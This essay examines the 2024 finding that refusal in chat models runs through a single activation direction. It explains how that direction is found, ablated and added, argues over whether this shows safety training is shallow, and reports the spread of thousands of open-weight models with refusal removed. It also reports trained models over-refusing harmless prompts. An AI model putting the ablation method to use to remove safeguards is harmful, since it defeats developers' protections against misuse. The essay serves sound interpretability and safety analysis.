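# Does a single refusal direction show that a model's refusal is shallow?

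## The refusal direction and the dispute about what it shows

Developers train chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, to answer most requests but refuse some, including requests for bomb-making instructions. In 2024 researchers found that refusal in 13 of these models depends on a single pattern in the numbers that the model computes. When they erased the pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. The result became one of the best-known in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. People still disagree about whether it exposes a weakness in safety training or only shows how a model represents a decision internally.

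### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the lists for the current token and the tokens before it to compute an update, which it adds to the current token's list. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A refusal therefore starts as a high probability for an opening like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

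Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the geometry. If a tiny model's activations average (2, 1, 1) on harmless requests and (2, 4, 5) on harmful ones, subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (0, 3, 4). This difference is a *direction*, meaning a fixed pattern across the numbers. Here, the first number stays the same while the second and third rise in the ratio of three to four. Researchers usually scale the direction to length one, in this case (0, 0.6, 0.8), because only the pattern matters, not its size.

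The *projection* is a single number that measures how strongly an activation shows the pattern. We calculate it by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the products. The harmless average has a projection of 1.4 and the harmful average 6.4. A new request whose activation is (7, 5, 5) has a projection of 7, so along this direction it belongs with the harmful requests. Its first number is far from that of either average, but this doesn't affect the projection. A real model has thousands of such dimensions at right angles to the direction, which can represent the request's language, its topic and much else.

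Researchers can also change the projection while the model runs. *Addition* adds some of the pattern to an activation, which raises the projection. *Ablation* sets the projection to zero and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. In the example, (7, 5, 5) becomes (7, 0.8, −0.6). This removes one of the tiny model's three dimensions. A real model has several thousand, so it is striking that removing just one can abolish a whole behaviour.

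### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not reliably decline harmful requests. Developers then train it further on conversations. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers, including refusals. In preference optimisation, it learns to make the better of two answers to the same request more probable. Another variety adds written reasoning to the samples, so that the model learns to explain why a request is safe or harmful before answering or declining.

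Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tried all three training methods on the same base models. One was Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The base model complied with 65.5% of 420 harmful prompts, many of them disguised. Imitation reduced this to 34.3%, imitation with reasoning to 6.7%, and preference optimisation to 1.2%. Training also made the model refuse more harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. The base model refused 6% of these, and the three trained versions refused between 34% and 60%.

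These methods train a model by scoring its output and adjusting its parameters. They don't specify how the model should arrive at a refusal, so any internal mechanism that produces the right output will do. Researchers have to look inside the model to learn which mechanism it uses.

### The experiment of 2024

The dispute starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They first tried to trace refusal through the model's individual components. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 post previewing the work, they report that this gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight. They then hypothesized that many different harmful requests all produce one intermediate feature, which puts the model into a refusing mode. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it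 should induce refusal.

They tested the idea on 13 open-source chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the end of each instruction, before the model began its reply. They subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get candidate directions, and kept the one that worked best on further prompts. This is the *refusal direction*, and changing the model's activations along it changes whether the model refuses.

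To test ablation, they used 100 new harmful requests from ten categories, including disinformation, fraud, malware and physical harm. They checked the replies for stock refusal phrases and had a second model judge whether they contained harmful content, since a reply could omit those phrases and still contain nothing harmful. Without ablation, the chat models refused nearly all of these requests. After they ablated the refusal direction, refusal largely disappeared and the models produced unsafe answers, with little effect on their other abilities.

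The researchers also added the direction while models responded to 100 harmless requests, which chat models normally answer, and the models refused. One model declined to list three benefits of yoga for physical health on the ground that the request promoted unethical and potentially dangerous behaviour. The preview has similar cases from Google's Gemma 7B, which refused to name five books about machine learning on the ground that machine learning can serve malicious purposes. The models made up reasons to fit the topic, which suggests that the direction triggers refusal as a whole course of action and does not just insert the words "I'm sorry". A fluent reason in a refusal is therefore poor evidence of what caused it, since the intervention, not the topic, caused these refusals.

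In the preview, the group chose each direction only by how well removing it blocked refusal. This selection did not guarantee that the same direction could also induce refusal, so that was a further finding.

In *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, Leung (2026) tested whether any rough interference would also lower refusal, using a small reproduction on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating the fitted direction lowered refusal of harmful requests that had not been used to find it, while ablating a random direction of matched size did not. This is one person's exercise on one small model, but the comparison is the right one, and the result matches what the original account predicts.

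The name "refusal direction" may mislead, because a difference of averages picks up whatever distinguishes the two sets of prompts, and harmful requests differ from harmless ones in topic and wording as well as in how the model responds. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this problem with a different kind of refusal, in which a small Qwen model declines because it does not know the answer. The raw difference of averages picked up the topic of the questions and how current their subject was. Arditi and his co-authors make no claim about what their directions represent. They say in the preview that the directions may stand for "harm" or "danger", or for something that no human concept matches.

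### Readable, steerable, removable, shallow

Discussions of the experiment often conflate four claims that require different evidence: that refusal is readable, that it is steerable, that it is removable, and that it is shallow.

An act-or-decline choice (whether to do what someone asks) is *readable* if one can predict it from the projection onto one direction, on prompts that were not used to find the direction. The 2024 evidence for this is good but slightly indirect. When the group plotted the activations, harmful and harmless requests separated along a single component, which matched the difference of averages after a certain layer. This shows a difference between kinds of request, but the model does not always refuse harmful requests. The preview cites an example from Zou and colleagues (2023), who found directions in Vicuna 13B that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.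 Adding a string of text to a request could make the model comply even though its activations along those directions still indicated a harmful request. Reading refusal therefore requires predicting the model's answer. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) tests this by taking directions found on general harmful requests and measuring how well they separate refusals from engaged replies when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, a subject left out of the prompts used to find the directions.

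A choice is *steerable* if it changes when someone moves the activations along a direction. A choice can be readable from the activations without being steerable, just as a thermometer shows a room's temperature but pushing up its mercury does not warm the room. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports medical errors that researchers could detect in the activations but could not correct by adding a fixed direction. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which adding a direction makes a model perform a task although applying the model's own output stage to that direction yields no coherent answer. Refusal is steerable, since adding its direction made the model refuse the yoga question.

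Adding the direction shows that it is enough to cause refusal, but not that removing it would stop refusal, since the model might have another way to produce refusals. Ablation tests this by setting the projection to zero, so that any remaining refusal must come from elsewhere. According to the preview, Rimsky and colleagues (2023) could steer a model towards or away from refusal in multiple-choice answers, but the same steering did not stop it from refusing when it wrote freely. The 2024 experiment did suppress refusal in free writing, on the kinds of harmful request it tested.

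The experiment showed that refusal can be read, steered and removed in the models and on the prompts it used. Whether refusal is *shallow* is a separate question. In this dispute, a choice is shallow if it rests on few or superficial cues, or if it has little connection with the rest of the model's computation. The opposite is a *well grounded* choice, which depends on a wide range of relevant facts about the request and changes when those facts change.

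Two models could both refuse through a single direction but on very different grounds. One might raise the projection onto the refusal direction whenever a request contains a word from a short list. The other might first weigh what the person wants, what the answer would make possible and how the words are meant, and raise the projection only if the balance comes out against helping. In either model, ablating the direction would remove refusal, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless questions, such as ones about yoga. The models differ in the computation that comes before the refusal direction, and the way to study that computation is to change facts about the request and check whether the model's choice changes accordingly. Arditi and his co-authors did not claim to have done this, and they list as a limitation that they do not fully understand how the direction is computed from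 harmful text.

Shallowness is thus inferred from the experiment rather than measured directly. The inference may be a good one, but it needs a further premise about what a well-grounded refusal would look like inside a model. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly accepts that localised components support the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but denies that they show safety as a whole to be "merely an appended filter".

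Part of the dispute is about what "shallow" means. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) follows Qi and colleagues in calling safety training shallow if it governs only the first few tokens of a reply. Nguyen and colleagues take it as a sign of shallowness when a few components produce most of the effect. Others call refusal shallow because it is easy to remove. In that last sense the experiment settles the question, since "shallow" just means "easy to remove". The usage becomes misleading when a writer shows that refusal is easy to remove and then treats this as proof that the model understands little about the requests it refuses.

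### Three views of the finding

*One direction is evidence of shallowness.* If refusal drew on everything a model has learned about harm, it should be so entangled with that knowledge that no single small change could remove it and leave the rest intact. Arditi himself, in an online comment, compared refusal with methods that disrupt a model's ability to produce harmful content at all. He likened refusal to an implicit classifier in front of the model, and called it shallow in that sense because the model can still produce the harmful answer.

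*Any decision would produce a single direction.* A model can either answer or decline, so however many considerations go into the choice, they must at some point combine into a push towards one or the other. A researcher who looks at that point will find something close to one direction, whether the model has deliberated well or badly. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, wrote in a later review of the paper that he had thought it "standard wisdom" at the time that most concepts are single directions, and had not expected the paper to be a big deal.

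Easy removal matters whether or not refusal is shallow. A safeguard that anyone with a copy of the model can switch off gives little protection, even if the judgement behind it was excellent. In his review, Nanda counted about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names refer to a version of the technique, and admitted that he had underestimated the demand.

The view that a single direction shows refusal to be shallow conflicts with the view that any decision, shallow or not, would produce such a direction. The concern that refusal is easy to remove is compatible with either view, because it does not depend on how the model decides whether to refuse.

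### Since 2024

The 13 models are now old. Their successors are more capable, developers have trained them differently, and many write out long reasoning before they answer. The preview warned that the result might not hold for later models.

It has held in several of them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model from the research institute Ai2, and refusal fell from 25% to zero. The drop was smaller than in the original experiment because the starting rate was low. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also uses a difference of averages, in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, and checks the result by both addition and ablation. This is an improvement because it ties the direction to what the model did and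 not just to the label on the prompt. *Risk and Refusal* computes refusal directions in six models, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, but intervenes on only two, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. For the other four, it provides evidence only about whether refusal can be read, not whether it can be removed.

Other results complicate the single-direction account. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The direction also depends on how a model learned to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in all three model families, the versions trained on written reasoning had refusal directions unlike those produced by the other two of their three training methods. Reblitz-Richardson studied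 GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, and found that this reasoning could lead the model into a refusal or out of one.

These are all open-weight models, so anyone can download and alter their parameters. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on a model that its developer offers only as a service, because they have no access to its activations.

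## The case that any yes-or-no decision would look like this

If any choice between answering and declining would end in a single direction, then finding one is little evidence that refusal is shallow, meaning that it rests on few or superficial cues.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. The best-known part of it is Nanda's remark about "standard wisdom". In the same review, at the end of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, he adds that many people had never heard that concepts are often single directions, so the paper "accidentally claimed some credit" for a broad finding others had already made. His remark is about how models store concepts, and he doesn't ask whether refusal is well grounded. Reblitz-Richardson comes closer to that question, arguing that ablation shows how easily refusal can be removed from a model but not what the decision to refuse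 was based on, yet still calls safety training shallow because it is easy to remove.

The post *refusal is redundantly distributed not localized a per layer* reports that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B does not depend on any single layer and that simple linear methods can reach it. From this it concludes that safety training produces "a surface-level fix, rather than a deep capability change", which is the inference the argument is meant to block.

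### The arithmetic at the output

The case begins with how a language model picks a word. For every token in its vocabulary, the model stores a fixed list of numbers, as long as an activation. To score a token, it multiplies the last activation by that token's list, number by number, and adds up the products. Some models also add a constant for each token. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) begins its analysis of refusal with the same two steps.

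Suppose that only two opening words are possible, "Sorry" for a refusal and "Sure" for an answer. Call their stored lists u_R and u_C, and call the last activation h. The *log-odds* of refusing is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when they are equal and positive when refusal is likelier. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the total, and the logarithm undoes the exponential, which leaves:

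log-odds of refusing = (u_R − u_C) · h + a constant

The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add calculation used in a projection. The activation therefore affects the choice only through its projection onto one direction, the difference between the two stored lists.

For example, suppose a model has three numbers per activation, with u_R = (2, 0, 1), u_C = (0, 1, 1), h = (1, 0.5, 3) and no constant. "Sorry" scores 5 and "Sure" scores 3.5, so the log-odds are 1.5 and the model refuses with a probability of 0.82. The difference u_R − u_C is (2, −1, 0), and its dot product with h is also 1.5. The third number in h is the largest, but it raises both scores equally, so it does not affect the choice.

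The direction can also be used to steer the model. Adding 0.3 of it to h gives (1.6, 0.2, 3), which doubles the log-odds to 3 and raises the probability of refusal to 0.95. Subtracting 0.6 of it from the original h gives (−0.2, 1.1, 3), with log-odds of −1.5 and a refusal probability of 0.18. Ablating the direction from the original h gives (0.4, 0.8, 3). Both words then score 3.8, so the odds are even. The third number is still 3, so whatever else it encodes about the request is unchanged.

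This direction exists without any training to create it, because the way the model turns activations into probabilities gives every pair of words such a direction, even "Paris" and "London". The derivation also takes h as given, so the choice can be read and steered along u_R − u_C whether the model produced h by matching a keyword or by weighing the request carefully.

### From even odds to compliance

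In this example, ablation leaves the model undecided, whereas the chat models of 2024 went on to comply. The difference comes from how harmless requests project onto the refusal direction. In *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, Arditi says that most harmless prompts have a projection of about zero, while harmful ones have a strongly positive projection. Setting the projection to zero therefore gives a harmful request the same projection as a typical harmless one, which the model normally answers. Arditi gives this as one reason why ablation works so well.

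The constant in the formula can stand for that habit. Suppose a model starts every request with log-odds of −3, which is a 5% chance of refusing. Someone asks how to track a phone without its owner noticing. One component of the model detects the secrecy and adds 4 to the log-odds. Another detects that the phone belongs to the user's eight-year-old and subtracts 2. The total is −1, which is a 27% chance of refusing. If the phone belongs to a former partner, the second component adds 1 instead, so the total is 2 and the chance of refusing is 88%.

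This imaginary model changes its answer when a relevant fact changes, as a well-grounded one should. Yet all its considerations act by moving the activation along one direction. Ablation deletes every one of them together and returns the model to −3, where it helps the former partner too. A cruder model that added 5 whenever it saw the words "phone" and "location" would refuse the former partner with the same 88% probability, and ablation would have the same effect on it. (It would also refuse the worried parent.)

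In the imaginary model, refusal depends on knowledge about secrecy and family relationships. Ablation removes the verdict the components computed from that knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in place. This bears on the argument that a well-grounded refusal would be too entangled with the model's knowledge to remove cleanly. Clean removal shows that the rest of the model can work without the verdict, but it doesn't show whether the verdict was computed from the model's knowledge.

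Adding considerations up is not crude either. A statistician who compares two hypotheses using independent pieces of evidence also gives each piece a log-odds contribution and sums the contributions. The result is one number, however many facts went into it and however carefully each was assessed.

### Where exact linearity ends

A real chat model can begin a refusal in several ways, so the simple formula does not hold exactly. When Arditi and colleagues measured a model's tendency to refuse from its first token, they added up the probabilities of typical opening words before taking the log-odds. The logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms, so no fixed direction captures this quantity exactly.

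If the three-number model has a second refusing word with the stored list (0, 2, 1), that word scores 4 when h is (1, 0.5, 3), and the total probability of refusing rises to 0.86. Ablating the old direction, (2, −1, 0), lowers the original refusing word to 3.8, level with "Sure", but raises the new word to 4.6, so the model still refuses with a probability of 0.76. Different directions separate the two refusing words from compliance. A single direction works approximately if the refusing words have similar stored lists or if one of them dominates, which is why Labunets looks to repeated refusal openings in the training data to explain the geometry.

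Normalisation is a smaller complication. Before computing scores, most models rescale the last activation according to its overall size. Arditi and colleagues omit this step from their summary for simplicity. In the three-number model, dividing h by its root-mean-square size reduces the log-odds from 1.5 to 0.81. If the third number were 6 instead of 3, they would fall to 0.43, even though the difference between the words doesn't involve that number. The rest of the activation can therefore make the model more or less confident, but under this kind of rescaling it can't reverse the choice or move the log-odds away from zero unless a constant is also involved.

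The opening word also doesn't always determine whether a model refuses. "I" can lead to "I can't help with that" or to "I'd start by checking the settings", and a model may begin to answer and then stop. So the arithmetic for a choice between two tokens doesn't cover the choice to act or decline, which concerns what the model ends up doing.

More general theory has similar limits. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a concept as linearly encoded if switching it on always moves the representation in the same direction, whatever values the other concepts take. This definition is stricter than the formula for log-odds, which allows two harmful requests in the three-number model to both raise the projection by 1 while moving the activation in different ways at right angles to the direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear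 Representation Hypothesis*, describe the 2024 work as showing that the way models compute probabilities, together with the usual training objective, favours linear structure.

The best-known formal framework, by Park and colleagues, covers only two-way concepts that a pair of single tokens can tell apart, such as "male" and "female". *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) criticises this restriction, and also criticises the framework because one pair of tokens can differ in several concepts at once. "Sorry" and "Sure" differ in mood and in whether the speaker is apologising, as well as in whether help will follow, so the difference between their stored lists will mix these concepts together.

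Lee and colleagues add that the proofs in this line of work hold only for the last layer, so the argument may not apply to the middle layers. Arditi and colleagues had excluded the final fifth of each model's layers from their search because a direction found there might act on the opening words themselves, and they were looking for something other than what the output arithmetic guarantees.

### Why one number would be enough

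The argument therefore has to explain why a model would form a single direction before it reaches the output. The obvious explanation is efficiency. Once a model has settled whether to answer, the later parts of the network require only the outcome, both for the opening word and for each token after it, because the model has to keep refusing after "I'm sorry". The preview of the 2024 paper compares the refusal feature to what Anthropic's interpretability team calls high-level action features, which set off behaviour lasting many tokens.

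A projection is a convenient way to store the outcome of a yes-or-no decision. Components in later layers read an activation by multiplying its numbers by weights and adding up the products, so each of them can read a projection in a single operation. If a model instead stored "refuse" as a rule about two numbers, declining when exactly one of them is positive, every component that needed the outcome would have to apply the rule again. The rule has no evident advantage to offset this repeated work, which is some reason to expect that training would not produce it.

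Limited space also favours using a single direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to store more features than they had dimensions. When each feature was active only rarely, the networks fitted the extra ones in by giving them directions that were not quite at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with each other. If two directions of length one have a projection of 0.1 on each other, a feature with strength 5 adds a spurious 0.5 to the reading of its neighbour. A model that used five directions for a two-way outcome would expose that outcome to more interference, and would also interfere more with its other features.

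This consideration is valid but weak. The networks were toy models, and interference does little harm between features that are rarely active together. A model may also benefit from redundancy. The post on redundancy reports that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B does not depend on any single layer. If so, training has not reduced the mechanism to the minimum in that model, even though each layer's contribution is simple.

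Image classifiers provide a more striking precedent. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training these networks after they had stopped making errors on the training images. The final-layer activations for each class moved closer together until they nearly matched the class average, and the averages became equally distant from one another. Three equally spaced points form a triangle, which lies in a plane. In general, K equally spaced points span K − 1 dimensions, so with two classes the activations end up nearly on a line.

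Any two class averages lie on a line, but the discovery was that the individual examples moved onto it as well, so that almost all the variation within each class disappeared. This matters for the dispute about refusal because the geometry depends on the number of classes and not on how the network tells them apart. A classifier that recognised cows by their anatomy and one that recognised them by the grass behind them could both collapse in this way on their training images, so the line would not show which of the two had learned something sensible.

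Chat models differ from these classifiers. Their training labels are tokens from a vocabulary of many thousands, and "refuse" and "comply" are not among them. Their training rarely continues until they make no errors. Full collapse would also ruin a chat model, because it would erase the details of the question that the model needs to write an answer. At most, the activations could draw together along the direction that separates refusing from complying while staying spread out along the others. Neural collapse therefore makes a single refusal direction more plausible but does not predict one.

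Better evidence for the efficiency account comes from the last token before a chat model's reply. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many directions the activations at this token effectively fill in four models, and the results ranged from 8.6 to 14.7. At the same layers, tokens within the request filled more than 33 directions in each of the three models for which the paper gives a figure. The last token seems to act as a narrow channel between the request and the reply. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that a separation between the content of a request and the decision about it is "architecturally favored, not a discovered surprise". We should therefore expect roughly this kind of separation from the model's knowledge in any decision made at this token, including refusal.

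The 11 kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues compared also fit this explanation. Their directions differ mainly in how they make the model refuse, not in how often it refuses. One number is enough to represent whether to refuse, but how to refuse has many possible answers and would need more. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives a theory for this, which assumes that each concept contributes to an activation along its own directions. Under that assumption, a concept with two values reduces to separation along one dimension, while a concept with more values needs a direction for each.

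Some known exceptions to linear representation have more than two values. In the studies that Lee and colleagues collect, days of the week form a circle and the numbers used in addition form a spiral. But having two values does not guarantee a linear representation. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear method was only 62% to 75% accurate at reading from the activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. It was 99% accurate at reading whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Both questions have two answers, but the model had stored only the answer to the second in a form that could be read from a single direction.

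The argument therefore makes sense only for choices that the model itself has to make. Whether a piece is "mine" or "yours" matters for predicting the next move in Othello, whichever player has black, just as whether to answer or decline matters for producing the next token of a reply. An outside observer can invent any number of yes-or-no questions about a request, and there is no reason to expect the model to have a direction for each.

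*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), which studies how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably, poses a problem even for this version. The paper counts a behaviour as one-dimensional if a single direction is enough both to induce and to suppress it, and further directions add little or nothing. Refusal that comes from safety training meets this standard, but in general contexts even five directions together failed to control refusal reliably.

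In both safety refusal and general refusal, the model either does what someone asks or declines. If every such choice passed through a single number that researchers could readily find and move, five directions should have been more than enough for general refusal. A defender of the argument can reply that general refusal covers loosely related cases, and that a model that lacks information and one that lacks an ability may decline by separate routes that meet only near the output. That may be true, but it would mean that choices do not always come together early enough to yield one convenient direction, so safety refusal's single direction still needs its own explanation. Labunets did not treat the result as obvious, writing in 2026 that the reason refusal collapses to one direction, across such a broad range of harmful prompts, had "remained elusive".

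### How much the finding should change one's mind

If the efficiency argument is right only some of the time, a single direction could still be evidence that refusal is shallow. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a single direction is when refusal is shallow than when it isn't. Wet pavements, for example, are poor evidence of rain in a town where the council washes the streets every morning, because they would be wet anyway.

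Suppose someone thinks a model's refusal is equally likely to be shallow or well grounded. Suppose also that a shallow refusal would show a single direction with probability 0.95. If a well-grounded refusal would show one with probability 0.90, then by Bayes' rule the finding raises the probability of shallowness only from 0.50 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51. If a well-grounded refusal would show one with probability only 0.30, the finding raises it to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 0.76, and is fairly strong evidence.

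The probability someone assigns to refusal being shallow after learning of the single direction also depends on their initial opinion. The table shows this probability for three initial opinions.

| Chance of a single direction if refusal is well grounded | Initial probability of shallowness 0.20 | Initial probability 0.50 | Initial probability 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
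| 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

In the top row, everyone's opinion stays about the same. Two people can both cite the 2024 experiment with complete confidence and still disagree about safety training as much as before. Someone who says that the direction "confirms" shallowness may be restating the 0.80 they started with.

If a well-grounded refusal has a 0.30 probability of showing a single direction, failing to find one would have cut the probability of shallowness from 0.50 to 0.07. If that probability is 0.90, the same failure would have cut it only to 0.33. Anyone who treats the direction as strong evidence of shallowness must therefore also accept that a failed ablation would have been strong evidence of good grounding. That is hard to defend, because a model could resist ablation merely by having several crude mechanisms instead of one.

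The 0.95 is doubtful for the same reason. A shallow refusal might consist of unrelated reflexes, one for weapons, one for drugs and one for insults, each with its own direction. If shallow refusals showed a single direction with a probability of only 0.70, and well-grounded ones with a probability of 0.90, the finding would count slightly against shallowness, lowering its probability to 0.44. This is plausible, because a single internal signal for very different kinds of harm could be a sign that the model has learned what they have in common, though it could equally be a sign that training taught it one stock reply to all of them.

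None of these probabilities comes from a measurement. The most important is the chance that a well-grounded refusal would show a single direction. The output arithmetic does not settle it, because the experiment's directions came from earlier in the network. The chance also depends on how much of the result one counts. Almost any hypothesis makes it likely that *some* direction predicts refusal, but a well-grounded refusal might be less likely to produce the more specific result, that ablating a direction from the middle of the network nearly abolishes refusal and does little other damage. The most direct way to estimate the chance is to look for single directions behind choices that nobody suspects of being shallow.

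## The case that easy removal is what matters

The 2024 result can be worrying just because refusal is easy to remove, however likely a well-grounded refusal is to show a single direction. This reply has a practical and a conceptual version. On the practical version, refusal is a safeguard and should be judged by how hard it is to defeat, which leaves open whether it is shallow. On the conceptual version, being easy to remove is part of what "shallow" means, because a commitment that can be removed while everything else stays intact was never connected to the rest. The practical version can be right even if the conceptual one is wrong, so they need separate answers.

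### The expected-harm argument

The practical form amounts to a calculation:

expected harm = people who want harmful help × share who get it × added chance of harm from the help × size of the harm

People can get help that a model would normally refuse by removing its refusal, or by downloading a copy from which someone else has removed it. Everyone else has to get past the refusal while it is still in place, for instance by disguising the request. If *r* is the share of people who use a model without refusal, and *g* is the chance that each of the others gets past refusal, the share who get help is *r* + (1 − *r*) × *g*.

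Grounding affects *g*. A refusal that depends on the request's purpose catches more disguised requests than one that responds to a few words. Suppose, for illustration, that working refusal fails 30% of the time if it is crude and 2% of the time if it is well grounded.

| Share who use a model without refusal | Share who get help if refusal is crude | Share who get help if refusal is well grounded |
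|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2% |
| 50% | 65% | 51% |
| 90% | 93% | 90% |

Good grounding cuts the number of people who get help by a factor of 15 when nobody can remove refusal, but it makes almost no difference when nine in ten people remove it. The practical form of the argument can therefore leave out grounding only where removal is easy and common.

The argument also doesn't depend on refusal lying along a single direction. Fine-tuning removes refusal too, so a model whose refusal lay along twenty directions would be no safer if a little extra training could undo it. The single direction matters here only because it made refusal easier to remove.

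### What removal costs

Arditi and colleagues wrote that their findings "underscore the brittleness of current safety fine-tuning methods". Their technique could alter a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $5 of computing. Unlike fine-tuning, it required no examples of harmful answers. The change was permanent, so one person could make an altered copy and pass it on.

The researchers did not think publishing the technique would much change the risk from open models, since people could already undo safety training in other ways. Their preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, adds that the developers of the models they studied had also published the base models, which had no safety training to remove.

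Nanda had reasoned similarly. He assumed that anyone who cared enough would use the existing methods, and that with an open model one such person is enough, because everyone else can use the result. The demand proved him wrong. He later counted roughly 5,000 altered models, three of which had more than 100,000 downloads each. He guesses the technique spread because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people wrote good software and tutorials for it. He still believes altered models would have been available without the paper.

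A lower price for removing refusal changes the behaviour of people who are merely curious, or who have little money or patience. They probably far outnumber determined people, who will pay whether it is $5 or $500. How much the lower price adds to expected harm depends on how many of the less determined people want something dangerous, which download figures don't measure.

Removal has become easier still. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) measures the effect of an automated tool that appeared in late 2025. People published about 89 newly altered models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half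 months after it.

Most users don't need to remove refusal themselves, because they can download a model that someone has already altered. Up to March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 copies that people had compressed and repackaged for ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. If Hugging Face takes down an original, copies of it remain on other accounts and sites.

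10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend altered models. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, around when altered models became easy to install and months before the automated tool appeared. This suggests that the difficulty of running altered models had held application builders back more than a shortage of them.

Other counts differ because they cover different things. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered with versions of the 2024 technique, up from about 600 in 2024, whereas 10a Labs included every method of removal. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites an audit that found over 8,600 altered versions with tens of millions of downloads. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*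 reports the largest figure, more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face in late September 2026 that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. That figure relies on publishers' claims about their models. None of these figures measures the number of users, since one person can download many models.

Removal also works well on the models people have tried. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, scores models out of 100 on how consistently they refuse requests a terrorist might make. According to CBS News, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before alteration and about 3 afterwards. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study with FAR.AI, an AI security non-profit, in which researchers bypassed the protections of all 21 leading open-weight models they tested by modifying the models.

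Official bodies held the same view by 2025. The UK AI Security Institute warned that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models "quickly and cheaply", and an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called the techniques for reducing risk from such models "immature".

### What an altered model can do

A model that has stopped refusing may still give little help. When Arditi and colleagues asked an altered Gemma 7B for a bomb-making tutorial, it suggested mixing baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt. These are roughly the ingredients of a bath bomb, and the model that judged the replies rated this one safe. In 2024 the researchers considered the consequences of defeating a chat assistant's refusal "modest", but expected them to grow as models became able to act in the world.

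Models have since become more capable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, reports that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were therefore part of what made release seem acceptable. The developer of an equally capable open-weight model can train it to refuse the same requests, but cannot ensure that it keeps refusing after people download it.

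Open-weight models may reach a given level of ability soon after closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's index of general capability was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer delays for some skills, with estimates of six to seven months for cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September).

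Even the average may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which are harder to train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate, the average gap would be nearly eight months. By any of these estimates, the developer of a closed model with a dangerous ability has only months before someone releases a comparable open model whose refusal anyone can remove.

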